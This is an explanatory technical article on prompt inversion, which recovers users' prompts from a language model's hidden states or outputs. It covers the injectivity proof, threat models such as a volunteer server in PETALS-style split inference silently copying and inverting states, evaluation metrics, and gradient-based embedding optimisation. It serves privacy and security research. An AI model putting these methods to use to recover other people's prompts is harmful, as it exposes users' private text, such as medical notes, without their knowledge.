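# Prompt inversion by optimising continuous embeddings and projecting them to tokens

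## What prompt inversion recovers, and from what

Prompt inversion recovers a prompt, the text given to a language model, from what the model computed or produced in response. It may start from the model's internal vectors, the scores it assigns to possible next words, or only its written reply. This matters in practice because several kinds of system now pass a model's internal vectors between machines in place of the text, assuming that nobody can turn the vectors back into words. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) traces the privacy case for such systems to that one assumption.

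### From prompt to hidden states

A model's tokeniser first cuts a prompt, such as "My friend is ill and cannot come to work today", into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols that the model treats as one unit. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary $V$. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that many inversion experiments still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits this prompt into ten, one per word. For newer models, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama-2, 128,000 for Llama-3 and about 152,000 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

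Next, the model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The token's row is its input embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. For a prompt $x$, $E(x)$ is the matrix of its tokens' input embeddings, stacked in order. Here it has ten rows of 768 numbers.

These rows then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in the Llama model. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one, called a hidden state (some papers say activation or internal state). Inside the layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other positions, and a further step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives the logits, one score for each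 token in $V$, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

An observer usually taps this computation somewhere in the middle. Write $F$ for all the layers before the tap and $A$ for the hidden states that come out there, so that

$$A = F(E(x)).$$

GPT-2 also adds to each embedding a vector that marks the token's position, and $F$ includes this step. $A$ has one row per token, so the observer can find the prompt's length by counting rows.

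GPT-2, Llama and most other text-generating models use causal attention, which means that the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. The first row of $A$ depends only on "My" and the second only on "My friend". Changing "today" to "tomorrow" would alter only the tenth row. Several of the best inversion methods depend on this property.

### The problem as a search

Inversion asks for the token sequence whose hidden states come closest to the observed ones:

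$$\min_{x' \in V^T} \; \lVert F(E(x')) - A \rVert^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, state the problem in this form. If $A$ arrived unaltered, the true prompt brings the distance to zero, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost every model of this type no other prompt does.

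Trying every sequence is infeasible. Ten positions with 50,257 choices each make $50{,}257^{10}$ candidate prompts, about $10^{47}$, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Causal attention lets the observer recover the tokens one at a time instead. The observer can test all 50,257 tokens against the first row of $A$, keep the one that matches, and then test the second row with the first token fixed. Ten positions then take at most 502,570 tests.

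Each test still requires running the model up to the tap, and Qu and colleagues consider even this reduced search impractical for a large model. The longest prompt that Dong and colleagues inverted had 4,112 tokens, on a model with a vocabulary of 128,000, so testing every token at every position would have taken over 500 million runs. Most of the work on inversion is about avoiding so many runs.

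### What the observer holds

The search above needs the hidden states at every position. This is the most informative signal inversion methods start from, and the only one of the four below that lets an observer check a guess about the third token before knowing the fourth. For the example prompt on the smallest GPT-2, the hidden states consist of 7,680 numbers.

The observer often has only one vector. Document search services commonly store one pooled vector per text, such as the average over all positions, and an observer might also obtain only the hidden state at the last position. Either way, all ten tokens must be recovered from 768 numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues' uniqueness result covers the last-position state, so in principle that state identifies the whole prompt, but they left an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

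Logits are a third kind of signal. GPT-2 computes all 50,257 next-token logits from the 768 numbers in its final hidden state by one matrix multiplication, so the logits contain no more information than those 768 numbers.

When the observer sees only the text of the reply, many prompts could have led to it. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the goal as finding a prompt that makes the model respond in much the same way, whether or not the user typed it.

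Prompt inversion tries to recover the text that someone is running through a trained model. Two related problems have similar names. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "model inversion" for attempts to recover a model's training data, and "gradient inversion" for recovering inputs from the gradients that machines exchange when they train a model jointly.

### Who gets to see hidden states

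Collaborative inference exposes them by design. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes 352 GB of graphics memory at 16-bit precision, far beyond any consumer card. In PETALS, the system that Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) presented in *Petals*, volunteers each serve a few consecutive layers and pass hidden states down the chain. The user's own machine, the client, keeps the embedding matrix and sends out the embeddings it has looked up. The designers warned that whoever serves the first layers can recover the input tokens, and advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. For the first server the task is hardly more than finding each vector's row in a public table. (*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a PETALS client that also runs a few layers itself, which would make the first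 server's task harder.)

That warning turned out to be too narrow. Qu and colleagues divided the 80 layers of Llama-65B among four participants and placed the attacker last, so 60 layers lay between the prompt and the intercepted states. They still recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. The other participants could not notice the attack, because the attacker's server computes its share correctly and only keeps a copy of what it received. Its operator works on the copy later, with no time limit.

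Such an attacker normally knows the model's weights (white-box access), because people pool their machines to run openly published models. Dong and colleagues add that a PETALS server needs the full set of weights to choose which layers to serve. With open weights, the attack in *Hidden No More* recovers prompts from hidden states almost perfectly on several models.

Newer systems keep the same structure. *Parallax* (2025) speeds up inference across volunteers' machines, and McKelvey (2026) describes how Block's *Mesh LLM* puts layers 0 to 15 of a large model on one machine and 16 to 31 on the next. Systems of this kind aim for throughput and do not treat privacy as a primary goal, as *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of several of them. That paper's design has only two parties, a trusted local device and an untrusted cloud server.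 *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-party split for models that take images along with text, in which the server's operator could recover up to 99% of the text tokens.

Auditors are a second group who could invert hidden states. These states carry usable signs of factual errors, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and planted backdoors, so a model's owner may let an outside firm probe them without showing it the users' prompts. Dong and colleagues point out that the firm could store the states and invert them. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked caches as another source. While a model generates text, it keeps vectors computed from the hidden states of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a PETALS server holds such a cache for as long as a session lasts. The most recent route needs no access to the software. In *Physical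 Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) estimated a hidden state from the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 and used it to reconstruct the gist of the prompt.

Inversion can also help defenders. Suhail and colleagues propose using it to find the various prompts that lead a model to an undesirable response, so that its developers can block them.

### Three approaches

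The methods fall into three groups. The first optimises and then projects. Gradient descent cannot search over tokens directly, since there is no small step from "friend" to "boyfriend", so these methods use a relaxation. They replace the unknown embeddings with free vectors, adjust the vectors until $F$ maps them close to $A$, and only then map each vector to a token, by default the one with the nearest input embedding. The second, token-by-token inversion, recovers the first token, fixes it, and continues from left to right, which causal attention makes possible. Both approaches run the model repeatedly, so they need its weights or a good substitute for them. The third trains a separate model, called a trained inverter, on pairs of texts and observed signals, then uses it to turn new signals into text. It can work without the weights, but it depends on training texts that resemble the prompts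 under attack. Some methods combine the first two approaches. Słowikowski and Majewski work token by token but run a gradient search at every position, while Qu and colleagues optimise all positions at once and then choose the tokens from left to right.

### Measuring success

Suppose an attack returns "My boyfriend is ill and cannot come to work today", and nine of the ten tokens are right. The common measures give conflicting ratings of how good this result is.

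- **Exact match** is the share of prompts recovered with every token right. This prompt counts as a failure.
- **Token accuracy** is the share of positions that hold the right token, here 90%.
- **F1** compares the two texts as collections of tokens, whatever their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the recovered text occurs in the original) and recall (how much of the original occurs in the recovered text). Both are 90% here, and so is F1.
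- **BLEU**, a measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four tokens. One wrong token breaks several runs, and the score comes to about 0.78. Had the error fallen on "and", in the middle of the sentence, it would have been 0.66.

An attack that made one such mistake in every prompt would have an F1 of 90% and an exact match of zero. One of Dong and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2 came close to this when it used the hidden states after layer 8, with an F1 of 87.9% and an exact match of 6.1%. From the hidden states after layer 2, its F1 was almost the same, at 88.2%, but its exact match was 52.6%. The errors were spread over more prompts at layer 8. Almost every prompt contained at least one, and those prompts lost about 13 points of F1 on average. At layer 2, nearly half the prompts contained an error, and the average loss among them was about 25 points.

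The gap between token-level scores and exact match widens with prompt length. If each token had an independent 99% chance of being right, inversion would recover a ten-token prompt perfectly about nine times in ten, but a 384-token prompt only about one time in fifty. Dong and colleagues got no exact matches on the longest medical and coding prompts they tried with Llama-3, although F1 reached 97.9% in the best case. One error was "boyfriend" for "friend". That error would hardly matter to someone reading stolen medical notes, so an exact-match score of zero badly understates what has leaked.

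High scores can also overstate how much an attack recovers. F1 ignores token order, so a scrambled prompt may score well. Token accuracy can understate recovery, because one extra token near the start shifts every token after it and can push the score towards zero. This affects trained inverters more than the other methods, which get the prompt's length from $A$. Some tokens are also more sensitive than others. Qu and colleagues measured the share of names and other key terms recovered in full, which was 66% in the experiment with 88.4% token accuracy.

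## Whether hidden states determine the prompt

Inversion can recover the exact prompt only if no other prompt leads to the same hidden states. A proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, released in October 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, shows that this condition holds in almost every model. Researchers had often assumed that some prompts must end in the same state, because attention averages vectors from many positions and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, discards the original mean and spread.

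Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, after the last layer of a model with parameters $\theta$. If a developer draws the initial parameters at random and takes any finite number $N$ of gradient descent steps, then with probability one

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_N) \neq r(s';\theta_N)$$

for all prompts that fit in the model's context window. A mapping that never sends two inputs to the same result is called injective. The theorem concerns a single vector, but it also covers an observer who holds the states at every position of an earlier layer. The model computes the final vector from those states, so two prompts that agreed on all of them would agree on the final vector too.

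### Why collisions are so rare

The proof takes two prompts at a time. Let $s$ be "My friend is ill and cannot come to work today" and $s'$ the same sentence with "boyfriend", and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The prompts collide exactly when $h(\theta)=0$. The function $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Matrix products, the exponentials in attention, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions all have this property, and so does any composition of them. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. A single parameter setting with $h(\theta)>0$ rules out the first case.

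Nikolaou and colleagues build such a setting by hand. For two prompts that end in different tokens or differ in length, they set the weights of every layer to zero, so that each layer passes on its input unchanged, and give the two final tokens or positions different embeddings. For a pair like the "friend" and "boyfriend" prompts, which differ only at position 2, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to position 2 and picks up the difference.

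The context window is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the set of parameter settings that make any pair collide still has measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a Gaussian or uniform distribution therefore "almost surely" avoid this set, meaning that they fall in it with probability zero.

Training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 preserves the result. To undo it, a gradient step $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$ would have to flatten a whole region of parameter space onto the collision set, which requires the determinant of the step's Jacobian, $I - \eta\nabla^2 L(\theta)$, to be zero throughout the region. This determinant is also real-analytic, and at $\theta = 0$ it equals $(1-\eta^2\lVert w\rVert^2)^d$, where $d$ is the embedding width and $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training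 target. That value is positive for every step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so the determinant vanishes only on a set of measure zero, and the step cannot flatten a region. The argument holds for each step in turn and for any choice of training batches.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem requires a real-analytic activation function. This excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed meet the requirement, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The training assumption is harder to meet. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

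It is easy to construct a model with collisions. If "friend" and "boyfriend" had identical rows in the embedding matrix, swapping one for the other would not change any hidden state. Two identical position vectors would also cause collisions if someone tuned the remaining weights to suppress other signs of position. Random initialisation does not produce either arrangement by chance.

Another exception holds for any choice of parameters. The formal model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but Llama and many other recent models use rotary embeddings, which introduce position only when the model computes attention weights. In such a model a repeated token starts with the same vector at every position, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out. In the prompt "no no no", attention at each position therefore averages identical vectors, and the average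 is the same whatever the attention weights. All three positions leave every layer with the same state, so "no", "no no" and "no no no" have the same last-token state. A special start token, which Llama's tokeniser adds by default, prevents this by including a different vector in the average. Even without a start token, an observer who has the states at all positions can tell these prompts apart by counting the states.

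### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. No pair was closer than the collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer, though the paper gives this last figure as 1.274 elsewhere. Much of the increase is due to the vectors getting longer in deeper layers. When von Strauss divided such distances by the average length of the states at each layer, the results stayed roughly constant across layers.

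The closest pairs were almost the same text. For Llama, they were typically code snippets that differed only in a few newlines at the end.

A sample of 100,000 is tiny compared with the $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten GPT-2 tokens, and randomly chosen texts are rarely near-duplicates, so the second test focused on hard cases. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma3-1B. Again they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which matches Gemma's vocabulary size, but ten prompts with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only about 12.6 billion. This test is most relevant to token-by-token inversion, which needs different next tokens to produce different states after the same beginning.

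They also tried prompts that call for the same next word. They put 10,000 different passages in front of "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", which leads to "dog" every time. The closest last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were still 6.2 apart. The state therefore retains information about the earlier text that the choice of the next word does not require. (An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity proof to the full distribution over next tokens.)

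For a given set of prompts, von Strauss defines the margin $m$ as the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than $m/2$, no two can become identical. Von Strauss measured margins on 100,000 texts in Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found no identical states at the models' usual 16-bit precision. Rounding the stored states to 8 bits also produced none. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of states became identical in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

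The margin $m$ helps to explain the difference. Rounding to steps of size $\delta$ moves each coordinate by at most $\delta/2$ and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so the states are sure to stay distinct if $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$. Von Strauss set $\delta$ at each layer from the largest coordinate in that layer, $R$. For Llama's 4,096 coordinates, the condition becomes roughly $R < 2m$ at 8 bits and $R < m/8$ at 4 bits. The 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. One very large coordinate makes the steps coarser for all the others, so a more careful rounding scheme might avoid some of the collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, but that changes how the model computes its states and does not round the states themselves.

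### What "almost surely" leaves open

The theorem applies to parameters drawn at random from a continuous range. A downloaded copy of Llama is one point in that range, with floating-point weights. A computer can store only finitely many such points, and a finite set has measure zero, so the theorem could hold even if every model that anyone has run had collisions. It makes collisions implausible in a given model but cannot rule them out, which is why the tests matter.

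A single observed vector cannot distinguish all long prompts, because there are more prompts than possible vectors. GPT-2 Small's last-token state has 768 coordinates. Stored at 16 bits each, they can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, or about $10^{3{,}699}$. GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and there are about $10^{4{,}814}$ prompts of that length, so some of them must share a state, whatever the weights. The same is true at every length from 787 tokens up. This argument does not apply when the observer has the states at every position, because each new token adds less than 16 bits to the prompt but 12,288 bits to the observed states. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a related limit on inputs. If a model cannot separate inputs closer than $\varepsilon$, and its input vectors have length at most $r$, then at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$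 inputs of $m$ vectors can have different effects (here $m$ is a length, not a margin).

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, identify one group of prompts that are likely to collide, which counting alone does not reveal. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, and prove that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. This happens because one extra copy among hundreds barely changes an average. The distance between the states can stay above zero at every length, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem requires, and still become too small for a 16-bit format to represent. Barbero and colleagues saw a related failure in Google's Gemini 1.5, which began to answer "one" at about 300 elements when asked for the last element of a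 long run of ones ending in a zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances in GPT-2 level off as prompts get longer, rather than shrinking towards zero. But they measured this on ordinary text, where long repetitions are rare. Their closest pairs, with the extra newlines, are mild versions of the case Barbero and colleagues analyse.

### A unique answer can still be hard to find

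Recovering a prompt from its hidden states may be hard even if they determine it, just as factoring the product of two large primes takes far more work than multiplying them. The injectivity proof shows that parameters that give two different prompts the same hidden state are rare, but it contains no procedure for finding the prompt and no lower bound on the distance between states.

In theory, the last hidden state alone is enough to determine the prompt, but an observer who has only that state can't confirm one token before guessing the next. Even with the states at every position, recovery depends on the method. Nikolaou and colleagues gave two algorithms the hidden states of 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, which contained enough information to recover the prompts. Their own token-by-token method, SIPIT, recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. HardPrompts, a gradient method that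 they adapted from work on models combining images and text, ran for an average of 6,133 seconds and recovered none.

### Unique among tokens, not among vectors

The theorem only compares token sequences with one another, so it gives no guarantee in the much larger space that gradient descent searches, where each position can hold any vector of 768 numbers.

A toy model with one number per token shows that a hidden state can determine the token without determining the continuous embedding. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings $-1$, $2$ and $3$, and the model computes $F(x)=x^2$. The hidden states are 1, 4 and 9, so each identifies its token. Now let the observed state be 4 and start gradient descent at $x=-1.5$. It moves to $x=-2$, which matches the observed state exactly. The nearest embedding is $-1$, so projection returns the wrong token. The optimisation gives no sign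 of this error, but running the projected token through the model reveals it, because the result is 1 instead of 4.

Real models have similar weaknesses. Layer normalisation maps the vectors $(1,2,3)$ and $(10,20,30)$ to almost exactly the same result. GPT-2 applies it before attention, so multiplying an input vector by ten barely affects what the first attention step computes from it. The residual connection carries the original vector past this step, so the layer as a whole can still preserve the change.

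Even if no two inputs produce exactly the same hidden states, many produce nearly the same ones. Because $F$ is continuous, each true embedding has infinitely many vectors around it whose hidden states match the observed ones to within any given tolerance. These vectors can lie far from the embedding in directions where $F$ changes slowly. A token's hidden states are separated by a margin from those of other tokens, but not from those of nearby vectors.

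Slight changes to the observed hidden states make it harder to recover the prompt. One such change is steering, in which a developer adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states. Noise is likely to have the same effect. The distance between the true prompt's states and the observed states is then no longer zero, and a free vector that corresponds to no token may fit the observed states better than the correct embedding does.

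The gap between vector and token also appears when the states are intact. Słowikowski and Majewski finish the search at each position before choosing a token, then measure the distance from the optimised vector to that token's embedding. They use this distance as a warning that the inversion may have gone wrong.

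## Optimising a free embedding vector, and why it drifts from real tokens

The simplest relaxation is to treat the ten unknown embeddings of the example prompt as free vectors, optimise them jointly, and map them to vocabulary tokens only at the end. This can recover nearly the whole prompt from the hidden states of shallow layers, but from those in the middle of a large model it often returns text that bears little resemblance to the original.

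### The basic loop

Let $v$ be a matrix with one row for each row of $A$, where each row of $v$ is as long as an input embedding. The method is as follows.

1. Fill $v$ with starting values, such as zeros or the embeddings of random tokens.
2. Run $v$ through the layers before the tap to get $F(v)$.
3. Compute the squared error $L(v) = \lVert F(v) - A \rVert^2$.
4. Backpropagate the error to the input, which gives the gradient $\nabla L(v) = 2\,J^{\top}(F(v) - A)$. The Jacobian $J$ holds the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number.
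5. Update $v \leftarrow v - \eta \nabla L(v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the error falls below a threshold or the step budget runs out, then replace each row of $v$ with the token whose embedding is nearest.

Training a model follows the same procedure, except that the weights change and the input stays fixed. Most implementations replace the plain update in step 5 with Adam, an optimiser that averages the gradient over recent steps and divides each coordinate of that average by the gradient's recent magnitude in that coordinate.

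Each pass takes one forward and one backward run for all positions together, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Qu and colleagues used 2,000 passes, and Dong and colleagues used up to 50,000. By comparison, an exhaustive left-to-right search for a ten-token GPT-2 prompt may need 502,570 runs.

Słowikowski and Majewski, who run the loop on one position at a time, found that starting from zeros or random token embeddings worked about equally well on GPT-2, while starting from random Gaussian vectors worked less well. They link this to zeros and token embeddings being in or near the region that real embeddings occupy.

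### A perfect match with the wrong token

The squaring model from the previous section, $F(v) = v^2$, illustrates the loop with different embeddings. Tokens A, B and C have the one-dimensional embeddings −2, 0.5 and 1.8, which give hidden states of 4, 0.25 and 3.24. Each state identifies its token because no two are equal. The observed state is 4, so the prompt was token A.

The loss is $L(v) = (v^2 - 4)^2$ and its gradient is $4v(v^2 - 4)$. Starting from $v = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.02, the first six updates give 1.24, 1.48, 1.70, 1.85, 1.94 and 1.97, while the loss falls from 9 to 0.01. The search converges to $v = 2$, where the loss is zero. The nearest embedding is 1.8, so projection returns C. Running C through the model as a discrete check reveals the error, because the output is 3.24 instead of 4.

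More steps would not help, because the loss is already zero. With small steps, the search ends at 2 from any start above zero and at −2 from any start below zero. If it starts at the embedding of a random token, it succeeds only when that token is A. A search that starts at exactly zero never moves, because the gradient there is zero, but this is a quirk of the symmetrical toy model.

Trying several starts takes little compute for one token. But if each of ten positions had an independent one-in-two chance of reaching the right side, only one start in 1,024 would, on average, get all ten there.

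Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, overlook this possibility. They cite the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues and reason that, under ideal conditions, driving the distance between hidden states to zero should guarantee perfect reconstruction. In the toy model, distinct tokens have distinct states and the distance reaches zero, but the result is still the wrong token. The theorem does not cover vectors such as 2 that belong to no token.

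### High accuracy at shallow layers

The basic loop nevertheless worked extremely well in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Their attack, ActInv, starts from random token embeddings, takes 2,000 Adam steps and then picks the token nearest to each optimised embedding. Its one notable change is to compare hidden states by cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' magnitude. They used the hidden states after each model's fifth layer and tested general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical queries averaging 112.

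ActInv's precision and recall both exceeded 98% on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Its weakest result was on Falcon3-1B, with about 96% precision and 92% recall. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 99.5%, slightly above the 98.5% of Qu and colleagues' full method, which constrains the search and checks candidate tokens. Five layers into these models, any drift seldom changes the nearest token.

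Fan and colleagues tested the effect of depth only up to layer 7. They used the smallest Qwen3 model and set half of the numbers in each hidden state to zero, because the attack was otherwise too successful for differences to show. On the general questions, precision fell from 99.8% after layer 2 to 77.7% after layer 7, and recall fell from 98.9% to 69.8%. This shows that depth makes damaged states harder to invert, but not how hard intact states would be to invert at layer 16 or 60.

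### Embedding Recovery at greater depth

Dong and colleagues went deeper with a version of the loop they call Embedding Recovery. It starts from zeros and uses AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the values slightly at each step. It keeps the vectors from the step with the lowest loss, then replaces each one with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

During these runs the vectors became longer than real embeddings, which Dong and colleagues describe as overfitting and blame for wrong tokens. Normalisation probably contributes to this growth, because it removes most of the information about a vector's length before attention. If the loss ignored length altogether, its gradient $g$ would be at right angles to $v$, and each plain gradient step would lengthen the vector:

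$$\lVert v - \eta g \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 .$$

The residual connection carries the length forward, so this can only be part of the explanation. Cosine similarity ignores length, so for Embedding Recovery to choose wrongly, the vectors must also have changed direction.

To counter the growth, Dong and colleagues add a distribution-matching penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi} \left\lVert \overline{\phi(v)} - \overline{\phi(W)} \right\rVert_2 .$$

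Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is the mean squared error between hidden states, $W$ is the embedding matrix, and $\phi$ is a neural network with random weights that turns each vector into a set of features. The bars denote averages over random batches of rows. The penalty is small when the optimised vectors have the same average features as the vocabulary. It can limit a general growth in vector length, but it does not tie any individual vector to a particular token.

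$\lambda$ is zero by default. Dong and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on their second method, Token Basis Selection. On coding prompts, the penalty raised F1 from 49.6% to 54.7% at the higher of two learning rates but lowered it from 76.2% to 72.5% at the lower one.

The tests of Embedding Recovery used the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat and 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, except for layer 16, which was tested on a random subset of 200. The sentence similarity score in the table measures how close the recovered text is in meaning to the original, with a maximum of 100.

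| Tap after layer | Exact match | F1 | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.61% | 88.22% | 94.24 |
| 8 | 6.05% | 87.86% | 95.74 |
| 16 | not reported | 7.56% | 50.35 |

At layer 8, exact match fell sharply while F1 held steady, because the typical error was a stray token in an otherwise readable prompt. In one case, "2/2/2017" came back as "två017", with the Swedish word for "two" in the date. By layer 16, the recovered text was no longer readable.

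These runs differed in learning rate as well as depth. To save time, Dong and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 below layer 8 and 0.01 for deeper layers, although they found elsewhere that deeper layers need lower rates. Some of the decline may therefore come from the learning rate.

Lost information cannot explain most of the unrestricted search's failure, because the hidden states still contained most of the prompt. Token Basis Selection, which restricts the vectors the search can reach, recovered 48.2% of the prompts exactly from layer 8 and reached an F1 of 69.1% at layer 16.

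### Wrong preimages

A preimage of a hidden state is any input that $F$ maps to it. In the toy model, 4 has the preimages −2 and 2, and only one of them is a token. Qu and colleagues argue that large models have many such false solutions. When they optimised vectors for Llama-7B without any constraint, the resulting values were far from those of the true embeddings. They attribute the gap to local minima, points from which every small change increases the loss, and say that most of these lie far from the true embedding.

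A local minimum may match the observed states almost perfectly, as $v = 2$ does, or it may leave a large error. Qu and colleagues describe the first kind, in which many different inputs give similar hidden states. Their comparison of values is evidence that the vectors drifted, but it would look much the same if the search had got stuck at a minimum with a large error.

Słowikowski and Majewski offer more direct evidence from GPT-2. At some positions the loss converged but the method still returned the wrong token, which they take as a sign of flat regions in the loss where the vector can settle away from the right embedding. They also ranked the true token by its distance from the vector during the search. For tokens the method recovered, the median rank reached the top of the list well before step 300. For the 26 tokens it got wrong in a run of 50 prompts, the median rank stayed far from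 the top throughout all 2,000 steps.

### Unstable gradients

The Jacobian in step 4 is a product of one Jacobian per layer, so its size can grow or shrink exponentially with depth. Suppose the toy model squares its input three times, giving $F(v) = v^8$. The three tokens still have distinct states: 256, 0.004 and 110. With a target of 256, the gradient of the loss is −32 at $v = 0.5$ and about 220 million at $v = 3$. With a single squaring and a target of 4, the gradients at the same points are −7.5 and 60. In the deeper model, a learning rate that moves $v$ by 0.1 at $v = 3$ would move it by less than a ten-millionth at $v = 0.5$.

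Dong and colleagues measured gradient norms near $10^{12}$ for Embedding Recovery at layer 8. A gradient of size one would reach that size if it grew 32-fold at each of eight layers. They conclude that exploding gradients drive the search into poor local minima, and note that Token Basis Selection keeps gradients about as small at deep layers as at shallow ones.

The measurement is striking, but there are two reasons to doubt the conclusion. AdamW divides out the gradient's overall scale, so a gradient that stayed near $10^{12}$ would produce steps of ordinary size. Problems arise when the gradient changes abruptly between steps and AdamW's running averages lag behind. Token Basis Selection also changes which vectors the search can easily reach, so its success does not isolate the effect of the gradients.

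Gradients can stay small in models of this size too. Qu and colleagues ran a search that built each input vector as a weighted average of real embeddings, and found that the gradient for a single vector in Llama-7B usually had a norm below 5. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that stability depends partly on which region of embedding space is searched.

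Some instability is easy to fix. With plain Adam, Słowikowski and Majewski saw the loss spike in the early steps and disrupt the search. When they clipped the gradient norm to 1 and decayed the learning rate on a cosine schedule, the loss fell smoothly and exact match improved. Learning rates above 0.05 made faster progress at first but overshot the narrow region around the true embedding. Their model has only 12 layers, so these measures may not be enough for a model like Llama-65B.

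### Near misses

A search can also find the right preimage and stop slightly short of it. Let $e$ be the true embedding and $v = e + \Delta$ the final vector, with a remaining error $r = F(v) - A$ in the hidden states. For small errors, $r \approx J\Delta$. If $s$ is the smallest factor by which $J$ stretches any direction, then $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is at most about $\lVert r \rVert / s$. The nearest token is certain to be the right one when $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is less than half the distance $d$ from $e$ to the closest other embedding. This holds if

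$$\lVert r \rVert < \frac{s\,d}{2} .$$

If we add a fourth token, D = −1.99, to the original toy model, then $d = 0.01$. The slope of $v^2$ at $v = -2$ has size $s = 4$, so the remaining error must be below 0.02 for the search to return A. A search that starts at −1, takes small steps and stops once the loss is under 0.001 ends near −1.992 and returns D. With a threshold of 0.0001, it continues to about −1.9975 and returns A.

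Real vocabularies have crowded regions of this kind. Of the 542 wrong tokens that Słowikowski and Majewski counted in 450 prompts, 417 began with a space, which in GPT-2 usually marks the start of a word. The most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Many common function words have embeddings that point in almost the same direction, so a tiny error can swap one for another. Names, technical terms and digits are further from their neighbours and were recovered more reliably. Qu and colleagues likewise found prepositions and punctuation hard to recover. Fan and colleagues cite isolated embeddings as a reason the medical queries, with their specialist terms, were easier to invert than general questions.

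Dong and colleagues also report a near miss, in which Token Basis Selection chose "boyfriend" instead of "friend". The correct token was the third most similar to the optimised vector.

The factor $s$ depends on the model as well as the depth. Fan and colleagues estimated how much each component of a layer amplifies an output error traced back to its input. In Falcon3-1B their estimates ranged from 0.116 to 5.281, with low values for the activation functions. They conclude that these nonlinear components help inversion, whereas Qu and colleagues regard nonlinearity as the main obstacle. Part of the disagreement may come from depth, since one group inverted five layers and the other up to 64.

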